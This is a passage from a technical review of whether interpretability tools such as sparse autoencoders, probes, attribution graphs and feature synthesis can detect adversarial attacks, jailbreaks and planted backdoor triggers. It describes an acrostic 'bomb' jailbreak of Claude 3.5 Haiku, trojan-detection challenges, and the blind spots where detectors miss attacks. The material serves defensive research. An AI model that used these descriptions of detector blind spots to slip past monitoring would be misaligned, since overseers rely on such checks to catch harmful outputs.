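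The correlation of 0.89 is probably less impressive than it looks. In two dimensions there are few ways to get from one class to another, so some of the correlation would arise with almost any successful attack. Poor accuracy doesn't explain the result, though. The narrowest network recognised only 59% of unaltered images, but ResNet-50, a different type of network, recognised 94.5% with the same narrow layer and had a correlation of 0.80. Even without an inserted layer, the vision transformer used fewer effective dimensions when trained with stronger weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

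Widening the layer removed most of the measured interference but left the networks about as easy to attack. On CIFAR-10, the average overlap between class directions fell from 0.61 with two dimensions to 0.12 with ten, while accuracy under attack rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%. Accuracy on blurred or noisy images rose from 50% to 77% over the same range, and the researchers cite this contrast as evidence that the vulnerability isn't just a loss of capacity. Interference may have remained in earlier layers, which they did not measure. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, but that they have not shown it to be necessary. An attack exploits whichever weakness takes the smallest change to the input, and in a wide network this may be something other than superposition.

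### Changing superposition and robustness in turn

Gorton and Lewis tested cause and effect in both directions. Their toy network compresses 100 features into 20 dimensions and tries to rebuild all 100:

h = Wx and x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A feature that the network represents has a direction of length about 1, and one that it ignores has a length of about 0. Adding up the squared entries of W therefore roughly counts the represented features, and dividing by 20 gives the number per dimension. Anything above 1 means superposition.

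Networks pack in more features when each one is rare, so the experimenters controlled the number of features per dimension by varying how often features appeared in the data. They trained 30 networks, with each feature present in anywhere from 100% to 10% of inputs, then attacked them with changes of up to 10% of the average input size. Vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension, except for a dip where features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. The dip may occur because such features mostly push each other's readings below zero, where the ReLU removes them. With the attack from *Toy Models of Superposition*, the correlation between superposition and vulnerability was about 0.99.

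They then trained networks to be more robust, using an equal mixture of clean and attacked inputs, and measured superposition. This adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension. But the networks were often more robust than expected from their level of superposition, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter as well as their number.

Nobody knows the true features of a real network, so Gorton and Lewis measured superposition indirectly. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of ResNet18 models that other researchers had adversarially trained to different strengths on ImageNet. Activations that contain more overlapping features should be harder for an autoencoder to reconstruct. The more robust the network, the lower the reconstruction error was, whether the autoencoder could use 8, 16 or 32 features at a time. Gorton and Lewis could think of no other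 cause for this. Shi and colleagues reply that possible confounding factors remain untested, which limits what can be inferred from the error about feature counts and interference. Gorton and Lewis also could not change superposition in ResNet18 to see whether robustness followed, so their evidence from a real network is only that changing robustness affects superposition, not the reverse.

A different indirect measure gives a different answer. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, also trained sparse autoencoders, but calculated an effective number of features from how evenly activation is spread over the dictionary:

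F = e^H, with H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is feature i's share of all activation. Ten equally active features give F = 10, whereas F is close to 1 if one feature accounts for nearly everything. Adversarial training could raise or lower this number. It tended to rise in large networks with easy tasks and to fall in small networks with hard ones. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, it fell by up to half in early layers and rose up to fourfold in deep ones. If superposition were the main cause of vulnerability, robust training should have reduced it everywhere. Both measures depend on the quality of the autoencoders, though, so the disagreement may be partly about measurement. Shi and colleagues regard the link as established in controlled examples, but its prevalence in ordinary deep networks as unresolved.

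### Attacks that use real patterns in the data

An older and widely accepted explanation doesn't involve the way networks store features. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, such as how furry an image is. With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if, for some positive ρ,

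E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ,

meaning that on average it points to the right class. It is robust if it remains useful after the worst change that an attacker is allowed to make:

E[min over δ of y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some positive γ.

A useful feature that fails this second condition is non-robust. For example, a texture too faint for people to notice might occur more often in photographs of dogs than in other photographs. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it doesn't favor fur over the texture. An attacker can then add the texture to a photograph of a panda to push the network toward classifying it as a dog.

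Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training on images that appear to have the wrong labels. They altered each CIFAR-10 training image slightly so that an existing network put it in another class, then used that class as its new label, so an image that looks like a dog might be labeled "cat". They trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. It got 63.3% right when they had chosen the new classes at random, and 43.7% when they had given all images from one class the same new class. Guessing would get 10%. In the second case, everything a person could see in the training images suggested the wrong answer, which is strong evidence that the network learned about the target class from the alterations. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the finding to medical images.

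Some attacks use no such pattern, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) call these adversarial bugs and consider them blind spots of one network. They identified them by checking whether an attack also affected four networks trained the same way from different random starting points. With changes of at most 1 level out of 255, about 64% of successful attacks on a CIFAR-10 network had little effect on the other four. With changes of up to 8 levels, that share fell to 0.2%. The attack on the panda, with changes of up to 16 levels, worked on three companies' models, so it is very unlikely to have depended on a blind spot in one of them.

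The relabelling experiment doesn't rule out superposition. Gorton and Lewis suggest that an attack built from interference is a combination of useful features, so a network trained on such attacks would learn something true. Stevinson and colleagues argue that a feature may be robust or brittle depending on how the network stores it. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) combined the two explanations in the toy network with 100 features and 20 dimensions, using 30 strong features to represent robust ones and 70 weak features to represent non-robust ones. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 weak features, which reduced superposition. But the strong features were 30 times as strong as the weak ones, so this result was likely from the start. The experiment shows that the explanations are compatible, but gives little evidence of how often either applies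 to real images.

### What a detector should look for

If an attack uses non-robust features, the altered panda contains genuine evidence of a dog, and the network processes that evidence much as it would in an unaltered photograph. A detector that looks for a foreign feature will therefore find none. The combination of visible evidence for a panda and invisible evidence for a dog is unusual, so the detector should look for that conflict, for instance by comparing the network's answer with that of a version that relies on features people can see. Tao and colleagues' face-recognition detector, AmI, did roughly this. But unaltered images can contain the same conflict. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unaltered test images on which adversarially trained networks do better than ordinary ones, and attributes this to non-robust features. A detector that looks for conflict might flag such images.

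Adversarial bugs need a different check because they are fragile. Crawford and colleagues built attacks to leave other networks unaffected, then applied small random crops, rotations and colour changes like those used in training. The network returned to the correct answer in 86% of cases, compared with under 5% for ordinary attacks. Comparing the network's answers on an image and on copies altered this way should catch most bugs but miss most other attacks.

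The superposition account predicts that many unrelated features will each be slightly more active than usual, in combinations that ordinary data doesn't produce. Gorton and Lewis found some evidence of this by counting the active autoencoder features in 100,000 images per condition. In the last stage of ResNet18, clean images had 126 active features on average and images attacked with PGD had 351. The published standard errors imply that the count for clean images typically varies by only about 22 around its average, so it would separate the two groups almost perfectly. With a simpler, single-step attack, the average was 128, so the count would be nearly useless for detecting that attack at that stage. The same attack raised the average in the first layer from 36 to 46, so an attack that barely changes the count in one layer can still change it noticeably in another.

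A defender who has examples of an attack could train a probe to detect it, even if the attack has no feature of its own. In the worked example, the 20 small changes together move the activations in one direction, which a probe could learn. But the next attacker may be able to use a different set of 20 features with much the same effect on "dog". The probe could then miss the new attack, except to the extent that the two attacks' directions overlap. This may be one reason why detectors trained on one attack do poorly on others. It remains a conjecture for jailbreaks, because these experiments used toy data and images, and someone who rewrites a whole prompt is not restricted to small changes.

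Looking for many weak features at once requires a list of them, which in a real network has to come from something like a sparse autoencoder. The list would be of little use if it left out the part of the activations that makes an attack work. In an exploratory test, Stevinson and colleagues passed the activations of successfully attacked images through existing autoencoders for a large vision transformer, one layer at a time, and let the network continue from the reconstruction. The network recovered the correct answer for only 1% to 2% of the images at three earlier layers and 11% at the last. The learned features therefore preserved most of what made the attacks succeed, even though the autoencoders were not trained specifically to capture attacks.

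## Learning features that nobody named

A sparse autoencoder learns a list of features, called a dictionary, from a model's activations, and people work out what the features mean afterwards. Nobody has to name an attack's features in advance, so Pai and colleagues' objection to circuit discovery does not apply. But the dictionary depends on the training data and method, and it can lack the features that an attack uses.

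### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers first run the model on a large collection of inputs and record the activations h at one layer. The first half of the autoencoder, the encoder, turns h into a strength for each feature:

aᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·h + bᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the direction along which the encoder reads feature i, and bᵢ is a constant that suppresses weak readings if it is negative. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activations from these strengths as well as it can:

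ĥ = c + Σ aᵢvᵢ

Here vᵢ is the direction of feature i, and c is a constant vector. Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss small on average:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ aᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, adds an amount proportional to each active feature's strength, and λ sets the proportion. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) uses a version in which every vᵢ has length 1. Without some such rule, training could make the penalty arbitrarily small by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions to compensate.

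In the toy network with two activations, "fur" had the direction (1, 0), "grass" (0, 1) and "snow" (0.6, 0.8). An image that contains only snow, at strength 1, has the activations (0.6, 0.8). The decoder could rebuild them exactly from fur at 0.6 and grass at 0.8, or from snow alone. The penalty favours snow alone, the correct description, because its total strength is 1 rather than 1.4.

The penalty also makes strengths too low. When only one feature is active, with true strength s, it gets the strength s − λ/2, or zero if s is below λ/2. A common alternative, top-k, drops the penalty, and the encoder instead keeps the k strongest readings and sets the rest to zero. This fixes the number of active features at a single position in a text or image at k, which affects any detector that counts them. An attack can still change which features are active, or how many different ones are active across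 the whole input.

A third variant, JumpReLU, learns a separate threshold for each feature and penalises the number of active features instead of their strengths. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that this penalty controls only the average number of active features, so some features are active on more than a tenth of all tokens, and these often have no clear meaning. They added a penalty that grows with the square of a feature's frequency, which removed most of these features but made reconstruction slightly worse.

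The method works on large models. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on a middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Many features were useless, however. In the largest autoencoder, 65% of the features were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

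### Labels come after training

After training, researchers must find out what each feature responds to. There are too many features to examine by hand, so they usually show a language model some texts that activate a feature strongly and others that don't, and ask what the first group has in common. They then test whether the label predicts the feature's activity on new texts. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, contrast this with concept bottleneck models, an older design in which the researcher chooses the concepts before training.

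A label may fit only part of a feature's behaviour. Templeton and colleagues found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. Its strongest activations are nearly all on references to the bridge, but it also activates more weakly on other bridges and tourist attractions. The researchers could measure how often the concept was present when a feature was active, but found it harder to measure how often the feature was active when the concept was present. A detector needs both measurements, because the first determines its false alarms and the second how many attacks it misses.

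A detector can also use unlabeled features. It might count them, compare their strengths with those on clean inputs, or feed them to a classifier. Labels mainly help the person who decides whether an alarm is justified.

### What the training data leave out

An autoencoder needs enough examples of a concept to learn a feature for it. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) describes an autoencoder that was trained on bird photographs and learned no separate feature for purple underparts, because very few of the birds had them. Templeton and colleagues estimate that if a concept appears once in a billion tokens, an autoencoder needs about a billion working features before one of them represents that concept alone.

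A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can lack a feature for a concept that is important to the model. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* examines a small chat model, Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, in which a known direction controls refusal. Autoencoders trained on web text could not rebuild this direction from a few interpretable features. The closest single feature was too broad and less effective at changing the model's behaviour. The proposed solution is to train the autoencoders on chats, which is practical for refusals because developers have plenty of examples, but harder for an attack that nobody has seen.

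Makelov and colleagues found a similar dependence on training data when they studied how a model completes "John gave a drink to" with the right name. They could change some of the information the model used by editing two to six features from autoencoders trained on sentences of this kind, but often had to edit 32 or more when the autoencoders were trained on general web text.

Some attackers translate their prompts, and a change of language can be enough to make a feature fail. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a feature that identified English texts containing the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99. On French translations, its AUROC was 0.64, and it did not respond to the French phrase at all. However, many features in Claude 3 Sonnet responded to the same concept in several languages, and some even responded to images of it.

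In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) derived conditions that can reveal when a dictionary no longer fits the data. One is that an optimal dictionary contains no feature that is active only when another is. If "labrador" is active only on images where "dog" is also active, the autoencoder can lower its loss by switching "dog" off for labradors, so that "dog" comes to mean "any dog except a labrador".

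Dorrell tested this on a GPT-2 small autoencoder trained on web text. None of 14 million pairs of features broke the condition on web text or English Wikipedia, but some did on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. One feature that responded to islands and beaches in web text responded to nested indentation in code. A label that is correct on ordinary text can therefore be wrong on unusual input, which is where a defender most needs it to be right. The check takes little compute, but because it compares features across many inputs, it can show that a service's traffic has changed without identifying the prompt responsible.

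### Weak features next to strong ones

An autoencoder can fail to learn a feature that is common in the training data and important to the model because a slightly stronger feature occurs alongside it. Makelov and colleagues call this occlusion. They found it in an attention head of GPT-2 small that uses both names in the sentence about Mary and John, the one to be copied and the repeated one. Removing the information about either name changed the difference between their scores by about 0.5, so both mattered to the answer. Across a wide range of training settings, the autoencoders learned features for many names in the copied role but for few in the repeated role.

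The features for the first role were slightly stronger, so the researchers weakened them and trained again. The more they weakened these features, the more features the autoencoders found for the repeated name. The effect also appeared in a simple simulation with random features.

Even a dictionary with all the right features can give a misleading description of weak ones. In the earlier worked example, an attacker raised 20 unrelated features by 0.2 each. All of them overlapped slightly with "dog", which gave "dog" a false reading of 0.4. Suppose that the dictionary contains all 21 features, and that λ is 0.4:

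| Description of the activations | Error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 20 features at 0.2 each | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| No features at all | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| "Dog" alone at 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.76 |

The last description has the lowest loss of any combination of strengths. An ideal encoder would therefore output a weak "dog" feature and none of the features that the attacker changed, and most of the evidence of the attack would end up in the reconstruction error. With λ at 0.1, the best description sets each of the 20 features to 0.14 and "dog" to only 0.06, so the attack becomes visible. A strong penalty keeps the list of features short and readable, but it can hide the pattern that an attack based on interference produces.

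Autoencoders can also divide one property among many features. Makelov and colleagues found that theirs split a simple binary property, which of the two names comes first, across ten or more features that had no clear individual meaning. An alarm on any one of these features would miss most cases.

### Different features on every run

The random numbers that training starts from affect which features an autoencoder learns. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on the same activations in the same order and varied only the random start. They paired each feature in one with a feature in the other to make the pairs as similar as possible overall. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder directions and matching by decoder directions gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least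 0.7 in both.

By this measure, two dictionaries of about 33,000 features for Pythia-160M, a small language model, shared 42% of their features. Two dictionaries of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Training more autoencoders reduced the fraction of unshared features only slowly. With nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one were absent from the other eight. Some of the unshared features had clear meanings, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. L1 autoencoders shared more of their features with one another than top-k autoencoders did.

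A dictionary can reconstruct activations well without learning reproducible features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. For the language model Gemma-2-2B, a dictionary trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed the activations nearly as well as the one trained on 500 million, but only 2% of the features were the same. With 50 million tokens, 29% were the same.

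It isn't clear how much this instability matters to a defender. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) suggests that some concepts lie along curved surfaces in the space of activations. Many sets of straight directions can cover such a surface equally well, so two runs may learn different features for the same concept. Ghosh and colleagues cite later work in which the unstable features contributed little to reconstruction or prediction, and groups of them covered much the same parts of the space on every run. If so, a detector that uses many features together should depend less on the random start than one that uses a single feature. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) aims to remove the instability with autoencoders that learn approximately the same features on every run.

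### The part that the dictionary fails to rebuild

If an attack uses a feature that never occurred in the training data, the dictionary has no entry for it. The missing feature should make the reconstruction worse, so a defender could still detect the attack by flagging inputs with a large reconstruction error. But this method makes little use of the learned features. An ordinary autoencoder, which compresses the activations through a narrow layer, should also reconstruct unfamiliar activations badly, and it may be easier to train.

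The defender has two better options. One is to train the dictionary on everything the service receives, including any attacks, and use a trusted set to learn which features are normally active. This doesn't require labeling the attacks, but an attack has to be common enough for the dictionary to learn a feature for it. The other is to look for unusual combinations of familiar features. This should work best if attacks exploit interference, because such attacks consist of ordinary features in unusual combinations. It may still work less well against attackers than against accidental anomalies, because an attacker can choose the combination.

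Measurements of the error give little support to the first answer. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) examined hundreds of autoencoders for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. A linear formula applied to the activations predicted between 70% and 95% of the variation in the size of the error. Small and large dictionaries also tended to have large errors on the same tokens. The size of the error therefore depends mostly on ordinary properties of the text, and a large error is weak evidence of a missing feature. This may be partly why the earlier study of altered images on Qwen2.5-VL found almost no difference in error between clean and attacked images. A detector might work better if it flagged errors much larger than the formula predicts.

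Engels and colleagues also predicted each component of the error itself and could account for roughly half of it. The other half stayed about the same size as dictionaries grew, provided that the number of active features stayed the same. New autoencoders trained on this half reconstructed it poorly and learned features that were harder to interpret. Yet it affected the model's predictions in proportion to its size, so it isn't just noise. An attack that worked through this half would be hard to see in the dictionary, and a larger dictionary would probably not help.

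No experiment has established that attacks work this way. In Stevinson and colleagues' exploratory test on an image model, the learned features preserved most of what made the attacks succeed.

### Good scores on untrained networks

Researchers often judge a dictionary by how well its labels predict its features' activity. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this measure by replacing the weights of Pythia models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters) with random numbers and training autoencoders on the resulting activations. For the largest model, the labels scored about as well as those for the trained network. As a control, they gave the trained network a new random representation of each word every time it occurred, and the scores fell to roughly chance.

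Much of this comes from the text. A random network still processes the same word in a similar way each time, so an autoencoder can learn a feature for that word and a language model can label it correctly. Features in the random networks responded to one or a few specific tokens at every depth, whereas features in the later layers of the trained networks responded to a wider range, as one would expect if they represented more abstract properties. The features in trained networks are therefore not meaningless, but a high average score does not show that a dictionary has captured anything the model learned.

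Chance can raise scores too. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* left the autoencoder itself untrained and looked for the feature that best matched each labelled property of an image. The matches improved steadily as the number of features grew from 128 to 4,096, because a larger set of random features is more likely to contain one that happens to fit. A defender who searches millions of features for one that separates a few dozen attacked inputs from clean ones faces the same problem, so they need to test the chosen feature on examples they didn't use in the search.

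### Learned features against ordinary probes

If a dictionary captures the concepts a model uses, a classifier built on a few of its features should ignore irrelevant details and work on new kinds of input. In 2025, Smith and colleagues tested this with harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B. They trained classifiers on harmful and harmless prompts, some wrapped in one of four jailbreaks, then tested the classifiers on prompts from other collections, wrapped in two new jailbreaks. To make the task harder, they also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking the model to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

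An ordinary linear probe on the activations reached an AUROC of 0.999 on the new prompts. Classifiers limited to one learned feature fit even the training examples poorly. With about 20 features, they were nearly perfect on familiar kinds of prompt but clearly worse on the new ones, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Training the autoencoders further on chats closed about half the gap.

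Some of the loss came from the dictionary. When the team trained an ordinary probe on the reconstructed activations, its score fell by about 0.002 on familiar prompts but by 0.04 to 0.05 on the new ones. The part the dictionary failed to reconstruct therefore contained information that helps detect unseen jailbreaks. The team offers several other explanations, including that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts in the model. These results, along with similar ones elsewhere, led the team to give research on improving sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

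The probe's success doesn't necessarily contradict Kirch and colleagues' finding that probes often failed on unseen jailbreak methods, because Kirch and colleagues predicted whether a jailbreak would succeed, whereas Smith and colleagues predicted only whether the request was harmful. Smith and colleagues also held out just two jailbreaks, and many of those they considered were variations on role-play. An AUROC of 0.999 on this test therefore doesn't guarantee that the probe would detect a very different attack, although the test does allow a fair comparison between the two kinds of classifier.

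The dictionary did help clean the data. Only the harmless collection contained questions, so a feature that responded to question marks was among the best at separating harmful from harmless prompts. The team removed such differences before training the final classifiers. The ordinary probe also benefited from the cleaner data, so the comparison may understate the dictionary's value.

Kantamneni and colleagues made a broader comparison on 113 classification tasks, ranging from recognising basketball players to detecting ungrammatical sentences. For each task, they used a validation set to choose the best of several standard methods, then checked whether adding a classifier based on learned features to the options improved the final result. With plenty of data, the added classifier was chosen on 14 tasks, but average performance fell slightly. Adding it also didn't help on average when they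 used few examples, made one class rare or falsified some of the labels. On eight tasks where the test inputs differed from the training inputs, for example in language, the learned features generally did worse than ordinary probes.

An earlier note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread had been more favourable to learned features, which matched or slightly outperformed raw activations on some tests of detecting biology-related text. That comparison used each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues found that using the highest value raised the share of tasks on which learned features beat ordinary probes from 2.2% to 19.6%. The share fell to 8.7% when they also gave the ordinary probes a suitable way to combine information from the whole prompt. The early advantage was probably due in large part to a weak baseline.

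Learned features can be more useful than ordinary probes when the labels are poor. Marks, an interpretability researcher, describes a company that wanted to stop a model from writing regular expressions, which are patterns for searching text. Learned features worked better than probes there, partly because it was hard to assemble good examples for training a probe. Kantamneni and colleagues studied a collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or not, in which about a quarter of the labels appeared to be wrong. A single learned feature classified those sentences correctly more often than a probe trained on the faulty labels. A defender with few or unreliable examples of an attack is in a comparable position. But features that work in one setting may not work in another. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* found that features for whether a question can be answered transferred inconsistently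 to new kinds of question.

### Discovering concepts instead of detecting them

Peng and colleagues argue that most of the negative results come from the wrong kind of task. In the tests above, the researcher already knows which concept to detect, such as harmful intent. A probe trained directly on the activations has an advantage there, because a dictionary's reconstruction of the activations can't contain more information than the originals. A dictionary is more useful when the researcher doesn't know which concept matters and needs a list to search.

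In one example, researchers wanted to know what makes people click on news headlines. They trained an autoencoder on numerical representations of the headlines, selected the features that best predicted the number of clicks, and only then labelled them. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than other methods, including asking a language model. A second study by the same lead author applied this approach to people's preferences among chatbot answers and found, among other things, a preference for toxic ones.

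Unreliable features do less harm when researchers use them to generate hypotheses than when a live detector depends on them. If a feature leads a researcher to suspect that headlines about protests attract readers, the researcher can check all the headlines for protests directly and discard the feature. A live detector has no such check unless someone builds one, so it will miss half the attacks if the feature it relies on misses half the cases.

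The defender's problem falls between the two kinds of task, because the attack's features are unknown, which favours a dictionary, but the defender also wants to catch the next attack automatically. In the headline study, researchers used each headline's click count to select features. A defender who has examples of an attack can instead use the difference between attacked and clean inputs, as in the Qwen2.5-VL study. If only clean inputs are available, the defender has to select features by how unusual their activity is, and unusual activity may have harmless causes.

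### Circuits made of learned features

Learned features can also serve as the units of a circuit. Peng and colleagues cite work by Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), who used a transcoder, a close relative of the sparse autoencoder. A transcoder uses a few learned features to build a later layer's output from an earlier layer's activations. The researchers drew an attribution graph for a single prompt, a form of query-level circuit discovery. The graph's nodes are active features, and its edges show how much each feature contributes to others and to the answer.

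In one example, a model wrote a couplet whose lines ended in "grab it" and "rabbit". A feature for "rabbit" was active at the end of the first line, before the model wrote the second. The researchers changed the features and observed the effect, which confirmed that the model had planned the rhyme. When the model added 36 and 59, it reached 95 by combining a feature that tracked the final digit, 5, with another that tracked a sum of roughly 40 and 50. Few people would have guessed these steps in advance.

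They also traced a jailbreak of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The prompt asked the model to join the first letters of four harmless words, which spelled "bomb", and then to explain how to make one. The model wrote the word, began to give instructions, and only then refused. According to the graph, separate groups of features supplied the letters, and the model did not connect the request with bombs until the word had appeared in its own answer. Even then, features that favour a grammatical continuation delayed the refusal until the end of a sentence.

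The graph also contains error nodes, which represent the parts of a layer's output that the learned features do not reconstruct. An error node can influence later features and the answer, but it has no label and no incoming edges, so tracing stops there. If much of an attack's effect passes through error nodes, the graph can show where the explanation is incomplete but not what is missing.

The researchers already knew the prompt was a jailbreak when they traced it, so they used the graph to explain the attack rather than detect it. The graph could still help improve a simpler detector. In this case, a detector that checked only the prompt for bombs would have run too early, but one that kept running while the model wrote could have stopped the answer at its first word.

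## Blind tests of finding a planted feature

To test whether interpretability can discover something unknown, experimenters can plant a feature in a model. They train the model so that the feature changes its behaviour, then give the model to investigators who don't know what the feature is. This is the fairest available test of discovery, because the experimenters know the answer and can mark every guess. Tracing a known jailbreak, such as the "bomb" prompt, doesn't test discovery. With an ordinary model, a plausible but false explanation may go unnoticed, and researchers may try one tool after another until one picks out the feature they already had in mind.

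Success in finding planted features may not carry over to attacks on an ordinary model, because the planted features are backdoors or trained habits. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, point out that planting tends to create a strong link between the trigger and the response, so a planted trigger may be much easier to find than a natural weakness. They also chose triggers that people can recognise, unlike the change that turned the panda into a dog.

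### Explaining an input or building one

An attribution map marks the parts of an input that contributed most to the model's answer. It might show that the model based its answer on a sticker rather than on the animal in the picture. But it can only explain an input the analyst already has, so it can't reveal a trigger that isn't in the analyst's data.

Attribution maps often fail to locate a trigger even when it is in the image. Casper and colleagues tested 16 attribution tools on images that contained planted patches and measured how closely each map matched the patch's position. Most tools struggled to beat an edge detector, which doesn't use the network. Only occlusion, which covers part of the image and records how the network's output changes, beat the edge detector consistently.

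Earlier studies reached similar conclusions. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, found that three kinds of explanation, including attribution, were ineffective when the user did not know which misleading cue the network relied on. Attribution also sometimes pointed to a cue the network did not use. Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, found that visualisations could expose networks with stark planted anomalies but did poorly on subtler ones.

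Feature synthesis needs no example of the attack. The analyst chooses an output t, such as the class "bullfrog", and an optimiser builds an input that produces it. To build a patch p that works when pasted into any image, the optimiser looks for the largest value of

E[log P(t | x with p pasted in)] − λR(p).

Here P is the probability that the network assigns to t, and E is the average over many images x and patch positions. R(p) is large for noisy patches, and λ sets how much the noise counts against them. The optimiser starts with a random patch, calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the total, adjusts the pixels and repeats. If the network has learned to output "bullfrog" whenever an image contains a smiley, the patch should gradually start to resemble a smiley.

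An attacker could use the same optimisation. The penalty R and the random positions are meant to keep the patch from turning into ordinary adversarial noise that means nothing to a person. They steer the search away from the faint patterns used in attacks like the one on the panda, so feature synthesis is poorly suited to such attacks.

### Twelve planted triggers

In their 2023 benchmark, Casper and colleagues planted 12 triggers in ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, by continuing its training with some wrong labels. Four triggers were patches, such as a smiley that made the network label images "bullfrog" 96% of the time. Four were styles, such as elephant skin, and redrawing images in that style made the network label them "ice cream" every time. The other four were objects that occurred naturally in photographs, such as a fork, which led to the label "cicada" 31% of the time. The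 researchers consider these the most realistic because networks also learn to associate objects, such as forks and food, from ordinary data.

They compared nine synthesis tools, seven from earlier work and two new ones. Some built an image that strongly activated one neuron in an inner layer or the output. Others built patches, pixel by pixel or with an image generator. One of the new tools, SNAFUE, made synthetic patches, then searched 265,457 patches of natural images for ones with similar activations and kept those that best fooled the network.

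The researchers judged the tools by how much they helped people find the triggers. They divided 1,000 participants into ten groups. Nine groups each saw pictures from one tool, and the tenth saw pictures from all nine. For each trigger, participants chose from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. With the best tool, participants chose correctly 49% of the time. Combining all the tools worked best overall, but not by a statistically significant margin, and no tool helped people find the style triggers. Pictures based on inner neurons were less useful than pictures based on the output, probably because the network recognises a trigger through many neurons at once.

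A defender would face a harder task, without eight options to choose from. The tools in this test also received the wrong class that each trigger produced. Some triggers, such as a green star that made the model label a wallet as an orangutan, worked only on one class of image, and for these the tools received that class too. Without this information, a defender would have to search 1,000 possible classes, or nearly a million pairs of classes.

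### Four secret triggers

The same network contained four more triggers, which the researchers kept secret for a competition. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of five entries. All four triggers were natural objects, and the competitors had to name them without a list of options.

| Secret trigger | Network's wrong answer | How often it worked | Entries that named it |
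|---|---|---|---|
| Spoon | Lawn mower | 24% | 5 of 5 |
| Carrot | Drum | 32% | 3 of 5 |
| Chair | Coho salmon | 18% | 4 of 5 |
| Potted plant | Punching bag | 40% | 3 of 5 |

Two entries named all four. One of them also set a new record on the original 12 triggers, although style triggers remained difficult. The other, TextCAVs, measured how sensitive each of the network's answers was to each concept on a long list that a language model had suggested. This method doesn't require anyone to guess the right feature in advance, as long as the feature is on the list.

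Both of these entries also compared the altered network with a clean one. TextCAVs, for example, favoured concepts that affected the altered network but not the clean one. This works well for finding something added to a network, but it is unlikely to reveal a weakness from ordinary training data, because the clean network probably has the same weakness.

### Weaknesses that nobody planted

Casper and colleagues also used SNAFUE to look for natural weaknesses in a smaller network, ResNet-18. Earlier researchers had published nine attacks that paste one natural image into another, and SNAFUE found working patches for all nine without human help. In other tests, a picture of a cat made the network misclassify an envelope as a carton, and pictures of young children made it misclassify a tandem bicycle as a tricycle. Feature synthesis can therefore find natural weaknesses as well as planted ones,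 at least when recognisable objects can exploit them.

SNAFUE worked much better when the two classes were similar. When the researchers tried to make the network mistake clothing for traffic-related objects, only one of 1,000 natural patches succeeded on at least half the images, while the synthetic patches usually succeeded on more than half. The network was therefore vulnerable to these attacks too, but SNAFUE could not easily reproduce them with natural images.

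A defender can find a weakness in a model without learning which one an attacker will choose. In the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, competitors were given language models with planted triggers and the forbidden texts those triggers produced, and had to find the triggers. In the experiments described in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), the best score for similarity to the real triggers was about 0.17, compared with 0.14 for random guesses. It was much easier to find other phrases that produced the same texts, which *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) calls unintended triggers. Each of these is also an adversarial input, and a model may have a great many of them.

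### Auditing games

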